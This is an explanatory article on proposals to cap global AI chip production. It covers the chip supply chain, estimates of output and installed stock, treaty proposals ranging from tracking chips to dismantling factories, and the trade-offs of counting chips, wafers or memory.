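# Capping the world's production of AI chips

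## How AI chips are made and who makes them

A cap on AI chip production would be a binding limit on how many advanced AI chips the world makes in a given period, usually a year. These chips supply the computing power for systems such as ChatGPT, and developers need many of them both to train a new system and to run it for users. Some people who want AI to develop more slowly, or under closer supervision, have therefore proposed limiting the supply of chips, though no government has adopted such a cap. A cap is more plausible for AI chips than for most goods because only a few companies make the machines, memory and silicon needed to produce them.

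At each manufacturing step, a regulator could count something different and would deal with a different company, so this section describes the steps in order.

### From design to server

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind; others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A chip as sold is a package holding several pieces of silicon. One or more logic dies do the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them deliver data fast enough to keep them busy.

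Making an AI chip starts with design, in which engineers decide what the chip has to do, describe its circuits, and use specialised software to turn the description into a physical layout for one particular factory process. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer by the AI policy think tank IAPS. Nvidia and AMD design chips and sell them to others. Google designs the architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Amazon's in-house chip unit gets similar help from Marvell and Alchip. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon don't run their own chip factories, so they depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's AI chips.

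A chip factory, or fab, works on wafers, polished discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Over hundreds of steps, machines lay down thin films, print a pattern on them and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, until the wafer carries a grid of identical dies. The industry measures a fab's activity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter the line. A wafer of the most advanced chips usually spends three months or more in the fab. Workers then cut it up and test the dies, and the share that works well enough to sell is the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and 42 of them work, the yield is 70%. When the yield improves, the same number of wafer starts produces more chips.

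Chipmakers call successive generations of this process "5 nm", "3 nm" and so on, though no part of the chip is exactly that size. Epoch AI assumes in its calculations that TSMC has about 90% (85% to 95%) of world capacity at 5 nm and below. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives.

The printing step, lithography, largely determines how fine the circuits can be. The machine shines ultraviolet light through or off a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, sold by ASML, Nikon and Canon, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in a single pass. Glass absorbs light of that wavelength, so EUV machines direct it with mirrors, in a vacuum. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines.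 A fab without EUV can still produce small features by printing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but this takes more steps and usually lowers the yield. Chinese fabs have used this method because export controls prevent them from buying EUV machines.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by stacking memory dies and running vertical wires through them. TSMC then joins the memory to the logic dies, a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin, densely wired slice of silicon, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting the logic wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. Including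 time in the fab, it takes roughly half a year to get from a wafer start to a finished accelerator, so a limit on wafer starts would take about that long to affect the supply of finished accelerators.

The last step is to assemble the chips into servers. Nvidia's most common arrangement for its Blackwell generation is a rack of 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs to direct them. Nvidia sells some servers complete, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of them.

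### How much of each step AI uses

AI chips take up very different shares of the three main inputs. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The rest of the logic went into products such as phones, PCs and networking equipment. A regulator who counted packaging wafers or HBM that year would therefore have counted almost only AI chips, but most of the logic wafers would have been for other products.

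All of these figures are indirect estimates. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's published revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each is about 400,000 wafers. Adjusting for TSMC's market share gives about 445,000 worldwide. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 3 nm shipments in that quarter at 385,000, close to Epoch AI's 400,000. TSMC publishes no comparable figures for packaging, so the CoWoS estimate interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end capacity figures. The HBM estimate is based mainly on Micron's statements that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

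Epoch AI estimates the wafers and memory used for AI chips from the number of accelerators each designer sold, the size of the dies, the yield and the memory in each chip. It adds the parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, and shifts everything back by some weeks because a chip sold in June used its memory around April. It then repeats the calculation thousands of times, varying the uncertain inputs.

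The sales numbers are inferred from revenue and estimated prices, and any errors in them carry through to everything else. One encouraging cross-check is that the share of HBM that Epoch AI could not assign to the four designers jumped to about 38% in the last quarter of 2024, just when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory ahead of new American export controls. The CoWoS share is less certain. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) put it at roughly 80–85% after TSMC's expansion during 2025, and the logic share at about 11%. The gap between the packaging and logic shares is too wide for any plausible error to close.

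Memory also accounts for a growing share of spending on components. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the component costs of the four designers' chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The rise is very likely real, though its exact size is less certain. If only the price of memory is uncertain, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, which do not overlap. They do overlap if the cost estimates for all components are wrong at once, each in the least favorable direction. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

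| Component | Main makers | Four designers' share of 2025 supply | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% | 52% | 63% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | over 90% (later estimate 80–85%) | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies, 3–5 nm | TSMC | about 12% (later estimate 11%) | 14% | 13% |
| Substrate, power delivery and other parts | various | no estimate | 15% | 10% |

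These are shares of the production cost, which is far below the selling price. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

### The tightest step in 2026

Chip output can grow only as fast as the supply of its scarcest input, and that input keeps changing. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, and the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then raised that capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. By then memory had become the scarcest input. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. Epoch AI expected in May 2026 that the memory shortage would last through 2027. The shortage has also affected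 makers of phones, cars and games consoles, which buy memory from the same three companies.

The packaging shortage continued to ease through 2026. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, a note adapted from an advisory firm's report, cites a projection from the market researcher TrendForce that the CoWoS shortfall would shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end. The note also argues that the real contest is now over which memory makers Nvidia certifies and how much it orders from each. This argument rests on early supply-chain estimates, and I give it less weight than the shortage of HBM itself.

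The supply of logic chips tightened as AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process, which had previously been used mostly by smartphone makers. Published estimates of AI's share of the process differ. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026, including the host processors and networking chips used alongside accelerators. They also projected that AI's share would reach 86% in 2027 and that demand would exceed the process's full capacity in the second half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. TrendForce's news service gave a lower figure of 36% of 3 nm capacity in 2026, citing the Taiwanese outlet Next Apple, which had itself cited TrendForce.

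SemiAnalysis's wider definition probably explains part of the gap. Both numbers are forecasts from the spring of 2026, so it is safest to treat them as the ends of a range. At either end, AI's share of 3 nm is now several times the 12% that Epoch AI found for advanced logic as a whole in 2025. Capacity at 3 nm also rose from around 130,000 wafers a month early in the year to 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter, according to a press report that TrendForce relayed in May.

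A shortage of logic chips is easier for AI companies to overcome than a shortage of memory, because they can outbid other customers for existing wafer capacity. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of smartphone makers' 3 nm wafer starts to AI would yield roughly 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs.

### Yearly output and installed stock

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count can mislead. The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of non-integer numbers) a chip can do each second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about two thousand trillion a second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that AI developers now commonly use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's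 TPU v7 equals about 2.3 H100s and Nvidia's B200 about 2.5, while the H20, which Nvidia weakened for sale in China, equals only 0.15. These figures compare peak speeds, and real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

The entries in Epoch AI's January 2026 data for the first three quarters of 2025 add up to about 7.7 million chips, or 9.7 million H100-equivalents. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's output was about 10.4 million chips, or 13.5 million H100-equivalents.

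The installed stock, or all AI chips in working use, was about 20 million chips at the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI for a more exact figure of 20.2 million. The stock's computing power was also about 20 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's entries to the end of 2024, which add up to nearly 7 million, and the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, but data for the last quarter were incomplete. The chip count and the computing-power total are close by coincidence, since newer chips are well above one H100-equivalent each and older or cheaper ones are well below it.

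These totals are cumulative sales, so they include chips that owners have since retired and chips not yet installed. They leave out smaller designers such as Microsoft and Meta. For most individual chip types, the uncertainty range spans a factor of about two. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, because it has disclosed some totals, and least reliable for Amazon. Nvidia reported that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, compared with about 2.5 million in Epoch AI's model.

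The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. If the industry trend held, all chipmakers together added nearly 10 million H100-equivalents that quarter, and the total stock passed 40 million. These industry figures are extrapolated from 2025 data, and no one has made an actual count.

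A cap on new production would not affect chips already in use, and only some of their owners are publicly known. Of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to specific companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

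## What has been proposed, from tracking production to shutting it down

The mildest proposal for controlling AI chip production is to track every new chip from the factory to the data centre that will use it, without limiting output. Stricter proposals would cap the growth of output, freeze output, or halt it while the factories go on making other products. The most drastic is to dismantle the factories. Most people who have proposed one of these measures want to delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. They disagree about how much of the chip industry has to stop to achieve that delay.

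### Early ideas

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause on frontier AI would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. This pause would include a moratorium on developing and producing some kinds of computing hardware. He was not campaigning for it. He thought it would have significant costs and that governments were unlikely to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger.

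Christiano included hardware because he thought that a pause only on large training runs in Western countries would have an ambiguous effect on global risk. If factories went on making chips, developers would have far more hardware when the pause ended and could catch up quickly. In the meantime, some of the work might move to countries with laxer rules.

An early treaty draft, which the campaigner Andrea Miotti co-wrote, proposed a "global compute cap" that would limit the computation used to develop a single AI system, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. States would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and report where they kept large concentrations of advanced hardware. They could still make any number of chips, whereas a production cap limits how much hardware exists, regardless of how it is used.

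### Tracking every new chip

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22 FLOP, and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

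Under Article VI, an international technical body would track each new AI chip from the manufacture of its logic and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, until its owner installed it in a declared facility. Any factory that the body could not track would have to stop making AI chips until the body could track it. Otherwise production would continue, because Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI systems and believe that inspectors can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones.

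Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to one another, but every sale of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of the coalition's leading states. Otherwise, a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Its factories could keep making chips for many years, while any AI chips it had bought would be useful for only a few.

The campaign group PauseAI also favours controlling chips without limiting their number. Its *Building the Pause Button* describes the industry's choke points at length, but its proposals for governments concern chips already made or sold. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require built-in software that stops a chip from working without a licence, and set up an authority to issue the licences.

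Tracking alone would not slow the growth of computing power. If sales kept rising at their recent rate, inspectors would have to watch a rapidly growing stock of chips, and the later a state left the agreement, the more hardware it would take with it.

### Capping or freezing output

MIRI's draft allows for this problem in the last paragraph of Article VI, under which "the Executive Council may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", though the draft sets no number. The limits would let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that a state could exploit if it withdrew. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either country could block a cap. A separate article restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, so that producing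 faster chips would be a harder way to get round a cap on how many are made.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes standing limits on chip production. Governments would first define a high-performance AI chip, for example by its computing density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard test. Countries or blocs such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would set quotas for their own manufacturers. An international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance" would coordinate these quotas, which are partly modeled on those for drugs and oil. Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand or stockpiles changed.

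A manufacturer would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota or falsified its records could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a production cap to leave less hardware for unmonitored training and to give regulators time to develop safety tests and other controls.

They do not propose a size for the quotas, and their list of countries leaves out China. They also do not discuss a difficulty with dividing the quotas by country. TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies, so if each government limited only its domestic manufacturers, Taiwan's quota would effectively set the world total, even though most of the companies that design and buy the chips are American.

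None of these proposals would freeze output at its current level. Such a freeze would still let the stock of chips grow. Holding output at its estimated rate for the third quarter of 2026 would roughly double the stock in a year, before subtracting any chips that owners retired. MIRI's formula of replacement plus modest expansion is much stricter because it comes close to freezing the stock.

### Halting production

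In February 2026 Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, proposed a full halt to the production and sale of new AI accelerators meant for training clusters in data centres. Governments would enforce it through export controls on EUV lithography machines and agreements with chip manufacturers. His main worry is openly released AI models, which trail the best closed ones by about three to fifteen months, according to estimates he cites. He argues that even if the leading companies made their own systems perfectly safe, others would soon have equally capable systems without the safeguards.

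He accepts that a halt would cost trillions of dollars and hurt fields such as weather modelling and medical imaging. Existing chips would keep running, so he thinks the halt would prevent the next generation of training runs but leave today's services in place. Governments could later lift it in steps to avoid a sudden jump in capability.

Manufacturers would struggle to tell which chips are "meant for training clusters", because developers use many of the same accelerators to train AI systems and to run them for customers. A manufacturer also can't know how a buyer will use a chip two years later. A halt of this kind would have to cover nearly all data-centre accelerators or depend on controls after the sale, which Knaan Harpaz considers impractical.

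MIRI treats a halt in production as the fallback. Scher and colleagues write that states could ban all new AI chips if inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, and MIRI's notes on the website If Anyone Builds It make the same point. A ban would leave smugglers with fewer chips to divert, but it would also prevent harmless uses of new chips. Inspectors would still have to check that factories were making only other kinds of chips.

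### Dismantling the factories

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger went further, calling for governments to "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain", by which he means getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back chips, perhaps paying well above the market price for any missing from the records. Countries would check on one another, and might have to watch former industry workers to keep them from starting again in secret.

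Krueger argues that removing the hardware early would make two worse outcomes less likely. He fears that if dangerous AI became cheap to build, governments would gradually adopt mass surveillance to find the people building it, or would bomb data centres after a disaster. He adds that the plan becomes less effective with time, as chips accumulate and chipmaking knowledge spreads.

Closing the most advanced factories would also cut off new processors for phones, PCs and networking equipment until manufacturers redesigned them for older factories. Krueger expects consumers to lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years, but this understates the loss. The size of the loss depends heavily on which factories would close, which he does not specify.

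### How common production caps are

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and marked only two as including caps on chip production: MIRI's treaty and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Six of the eight include tracking of chip production.

Even the count of two needs qualifying, because Koopmanschap and Barten mark a proposal if it contains at least one measure of a given type. A cap that the United States and China may choose to impose therefore counts the same as a system built around quotas. Only Al Ramiah and colleagues make a cap part of how their plan ordinarily works.

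The count also misses some support for stricter measures. Koopmanschap and Barten left out proposals that introduce a single policy, which would exclude a bare call for a halt. Four of the eight proposals focus on how to verify an agreement and leave its limits open, so their authors did not necessarily reject a cap. Still, detailed proposals usually call for tracking production and rarely for a fixed limit on output.

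### The case for acting on production

Knaan Harpaz makes the most direct case for targeting factories. Harpaz argues that a government that wants to restrain AI should limit the hardware, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. Controls on models and methods will fail, in Harpaz's view, because software spreads freely and nobody can recall it. Harpaz focuses on chip factories because they are few, enormous and dependent on a handful of suppliers, whereas data centres are easy to hide.

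AI developers need large numbers of chips today but may not in the future. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year. If it continued, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete that training in about a week. A chip shortage might slow the trend, because researchers also need chips to test new methods. But a limit on production alone would become less effective over time, so MIRI's draft also restricts research on AI methods.

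The claim that software is beyond control is strong for models that developers have already released. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people using those whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. The claim is weaker for future research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers, though this would be intrusive.

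Advocates disagree about how hard it is to hide a data centre. Knaan Harpaz thinks it is easy, while Krueger thinks the demand for power and cooling makes it hard. Koopmanschap and Barten say it depends on size. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. One with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners actively conceal them. Their 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis of satellite images, in which software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

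Chip factories are much harder to hide than data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips, and they expect this to hold for some years. If dangerous AI came to need less hardware, smaller and simpler factories might be enough, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied. Knaan Harpaz's argument is strong on this point.

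Even a factory that can be seen may be hard to control. A country outside the agreement can build one openly. A factory in a participating country can make AI chips on the same lines as phone processors, so inspectors need to know what is on the wafers. Finished AI chips are easier to tell apart from phone processors because they carry large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

The number of relevant factories also depends on the definition of an AI chip. PauseAI notes that the chip designer Groq has used a 14 nm process, several generations behind the leading one. A cap on only the newest factories would not limit production of such chips, but extending it to older factories would involve many more companies.

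One advantage of production limits over limits on use is that they rely less on technology that does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues think reliable devices for monitoring chips remotely are probably two to five years away, and would rely on inspectors inside data centres until then. Another idea is to restrict the connections between chips so that nobody can combine thousands of chips for one training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt this will work for long, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models over connections about a hundred times slower than was previously necessary, with comparable results.

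A production limit would not affect the chips already in use, which are more than enough for the training runs that MIRI wants to ban. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would take about 12 days. A cap on new chips therefore could not enforce a ban on training runs of that size, though it could limit the growth of the largest runs and of the number of AI systems in use. Stopping dangerous training altogether would also require control over existing chips.

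### Breakout time

The best argument for going beyond a cap concerns breakout time, which is how long a state that quits or breaks an agreement would need to build the forbidden capacity. MIRI's treaty would forbid superintelligence but leave the data centres needed to pursue it standing, under inspection. A state could expel the inspectors and start training on the chips it already had.

If states had instead decommissioned both their chips and the factories, Scher and colleagues suggest, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Other countries would probably notice and have time to respond. The estimate of a decade is a judgment rather than a calculation, but the way the industry works makes a long delay plausible. Krueger points out that no individual TSMC employee knows how to make the most advanced chips. The knowledge belongs to the company's teams, and much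 of it would be lost if they broke up. The estimate assumes that AI methods don't improve so much that a country could manage with simpler chips.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless decide against decommissioning. They think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, so they are not convinced that a longer breakout time is worth losing every service that runs on AI chips.

A halt would protect less than dismantling if the factories stayed open for other products, because their machines and staff would remain ready. An accelerator takes roughly half a year to make, so a country with its own complete supply chain could have new chips within a year of leaving the agreement. A cap would protect even less, since the existing chips and the production lines would both remain in use. It would help mainly by keeping the stock of chips smaller and discouraging companies from building spare capacity,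 which is the purpose MIRI gives for its optional limit.

The choice depends largely on whether a designer is more worried about secret violations or open withdrawal. Good inspections can expose a secret project early, so a short breakout time may be tolerable if other states act quickly. Inspections offer much less protection when a major power leaves openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project. If the United States or China left, other states might not be able to stop it within a few months, so the years that decommissioning could add would matter far more.

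## Choosing whether to count chips, wafers or computing power

Before anyone can debate the size of a production cap, its drafters must decide which chips it covers and whether to count finished chips, silicon wafers, memory or computing power. Both choices will affect how companies design their products, because every measure leaves some way to get more useful computing from the same count.

### Which chips fall under the cap

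Koopmanschap and Barten point out that any agreement relying on hardware has to specify the chip types it covers. They consider only AI accelerators and leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors to later research. Treaty drafters could not do the same, because a company might sell an accelerator as a gaming card.

American export controls offer the most developed legal test. The US government introduced its present form in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced an earlier four-part test with two simpler paragraphs. The main quantity is Total Processing Performance (TPP):

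TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. Bit length is the size of those numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counted this way, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale because, as the AI hosting company Baseten explains, speed generally doubles when precision halves. If a chip's formats give different scores, its TPP is the highest one.

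The rule's other quantity relates this score to the size of the silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers use at about 16 nm and below. The H100's die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4.

A chip falls into the stricter category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A second category covers weaker chips, such as those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centres. Officials keep amending these entries, so a treaty drafter would need to start from the latest text. The Bureau of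 Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), for instance, corrected one in February 2025.

The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting around the 4,800 threshold by linking many small chips that each score below it. But a designer can lower a chip's density by enlarging the die or switching parts of it off. Nvidia's H20, which the company made for China after the 2023 rule, has a die as large as the H100's but a TPP of only 2,368, which gives it a density of 2.9. Both numbers are just below the thresholds for the second category.

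The H20 has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than the H100's 80 GB, and memory matters a great deal when a chip runs AI models for users. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, citing its memory and interconnect speed. A test that covered every package containing HBM would have covered the H20 from the start. It would also cover some processors for scientific computing, such as Intel's Xeon Max, but not accelerators without HBM, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which was announced in 2025 and uses graphics memory instead. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) mentions the Rubin CPX as an early sign that chips for AI agents are becoming more specialised.

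Cerebras also makes an accelerator without HBM, building a single chip out of a whole wafer. The chip measures roughly 46,000 mm² and holds 44 GB of memory on the silicon, according to the newsletter writer sgopaluni in *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*. A separate appliance streams in models too big for that memory.

Interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, is a weaker test on its own. The original American rule of October 2022 applied only to chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept full processing speed but had 400 GB/s links. The 2023 rule dropped the interconnect condition.

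| Chip | TPP | Density | TPP and density test (2023) | Any HBM | Links of 600 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | caught | caught | caught |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | caught | caught | missed |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | missed | caught | caught |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 8.7 | caught | missed | missed |
| Laptop processor with AI unit | 960 | about 5 | missed | missed | missed |

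The laptop row assumes 120 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the total that Intel advertised for its Lunar Lake processors, and about 190 mm² of silicon. Such a chip has a higher performance density than the H20, so a density test without a minimum TPP would cover millions of laptops. Desktop chips come closer to the threshold. Nvidia's GB10, which combines a CPU and a GPU for small workstations, has a TPP of about 2,000, and whether it is covered depends on its die area and on the exemption for chips outside data centres.

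Gaming cards are harder to classify. The RTX 4090 exceeds the 4,800 threshold, and Nvidia responded by selling a slightly slower version in China that did not. A cap that excluded gaming cards would encourage data centres to buy them, though the slow links between cards make them poor at training large models. Including them would restrict gamers too, unless gamers had a separate allowance.

A workable definition can combine these tests. A covered chip would be any finished package with a TPP of at least 4,800, or any package with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also has either HBM or a density of at least 5.92. This would cover the H20, the H800, the Rubin CPX and Cerebras's chip, but not ordinary laptop processors. It would also include many gaming chips, including those in some gaming laptops. If the agreement copied the American exemption for chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed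 for data centres, only the strongest gaming cards would still count. The score should apply to the whole package, so that dividing a processor into several dies doesn't take it below the line. Regulators could also use interconnect speed to identify processors split into several packages, and add up the scores of small packages that fast links join into one processor.

### Counting finished chips

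A limit on finished covered chips is the easiest to explain. Regulators would need the number of packages that pass final testing, which designers such as Nvidia and packaging companies such as TSMC already record. They would have to count chips when they are finished, not when they are sold, or companies could stockpile chips outside the cap. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers.

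The obvious way for chipmakers to respond to a cap on the number of chips is to put more silicon into each package. Nvidia's B200 already joins two dies, each about as large as the H100's, and counts as one chip. Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, which has 57 times the area of one B200 die, would also count as one.

Ordinary product changes have a similar effect over much shorter periods. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average TPU shipped therefore became about 21% more powerful in three months, and a cap on the number of chips would not have counted any of that improvement.

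### Counting wafers

A wafer cap would limit the silicon that goes into covered chips. TSMC knows how many wafers it processes for each customer but doesn't publish the numbers. Outsiders' estimates are good enough to spot a large discrepancy but too rough to enforce a limit. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3 nm shipments were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in each quarter of 2025, perhaps because Epoch AI assumes the same price per wafer all year. The agreement would also have to specify whether a wafer counts when it enters the production line or when it leaves, which can be three months later for advanced chips.

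A chip factory may not know how fast the finished product will be. In a January 2025 rule, the US Commerce Department dealt with this by telling factories to presume that an advanced logic chip was controlled unless an approved designer attested that it was not, or an eligible factory or packaging company confirmed that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). Counting transistors is cruder than calculating TPP, but the companies that make the chip can do it.

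A standard approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is:

N ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives 86.8. The second term subtracts 23.4 for the incomplete dies around the edge. That leaves about 63 complete dies, or 44 good ones at a 70% yield. The formula ignores the narrow gaps between dies and the unusable rim, so a real wafer may hold slightly fewer.

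A wafer cap would favour chiplets, smaller dies that designers combine in one package, because designers could get more working silicon from each wafer. If they split the 814 mm² die in half, the formula gives 140 half-size dies, enough for 70 pairs, because smaller dies waste less space at the wafer's edge. Yield also improves. If 70% of the large dies have no random defects, about 84% of the half-size ones will have none (the square root of 0.7). The wafer then supplies about 58 good pairs instead of 44 good large dies, a third more working silicon, though the connections between the halves would reduce this gain.

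Companies could also move to a finer process, which fits more transistors into the same area, or make a chip's input and output circuits on older wafers that the cap might not cover. Limiting CoWoS wafers would come closer to counting only AI chips, but other packaging methods would need their own conversion rates.

### Counting memory

The three HBM makers know how many stacks they ship and how much memory each stack holds, but none consistently publishes these figures. So Epoch AI had to estimate the market in dollars and assume a price for each generation of memory.

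If the cap counted stacks, manufacturers would fit more memory into each stack. The H100 has five stacks for its 80 GB, or 16 GB each. OpenAI's new Jalapeño accelerator, developed with Broadcom, has six for 216 GB, or 36 GB each. Counting bits would remove this loophole but would still not account for speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, Jalapeño reads its 216 GB at 15.4 TB a second, while Nvidia's GB300 reads its 288 GB at 8 TB a second. Per gigabyte, Jalapeño's memory is about two and a half times as fast.

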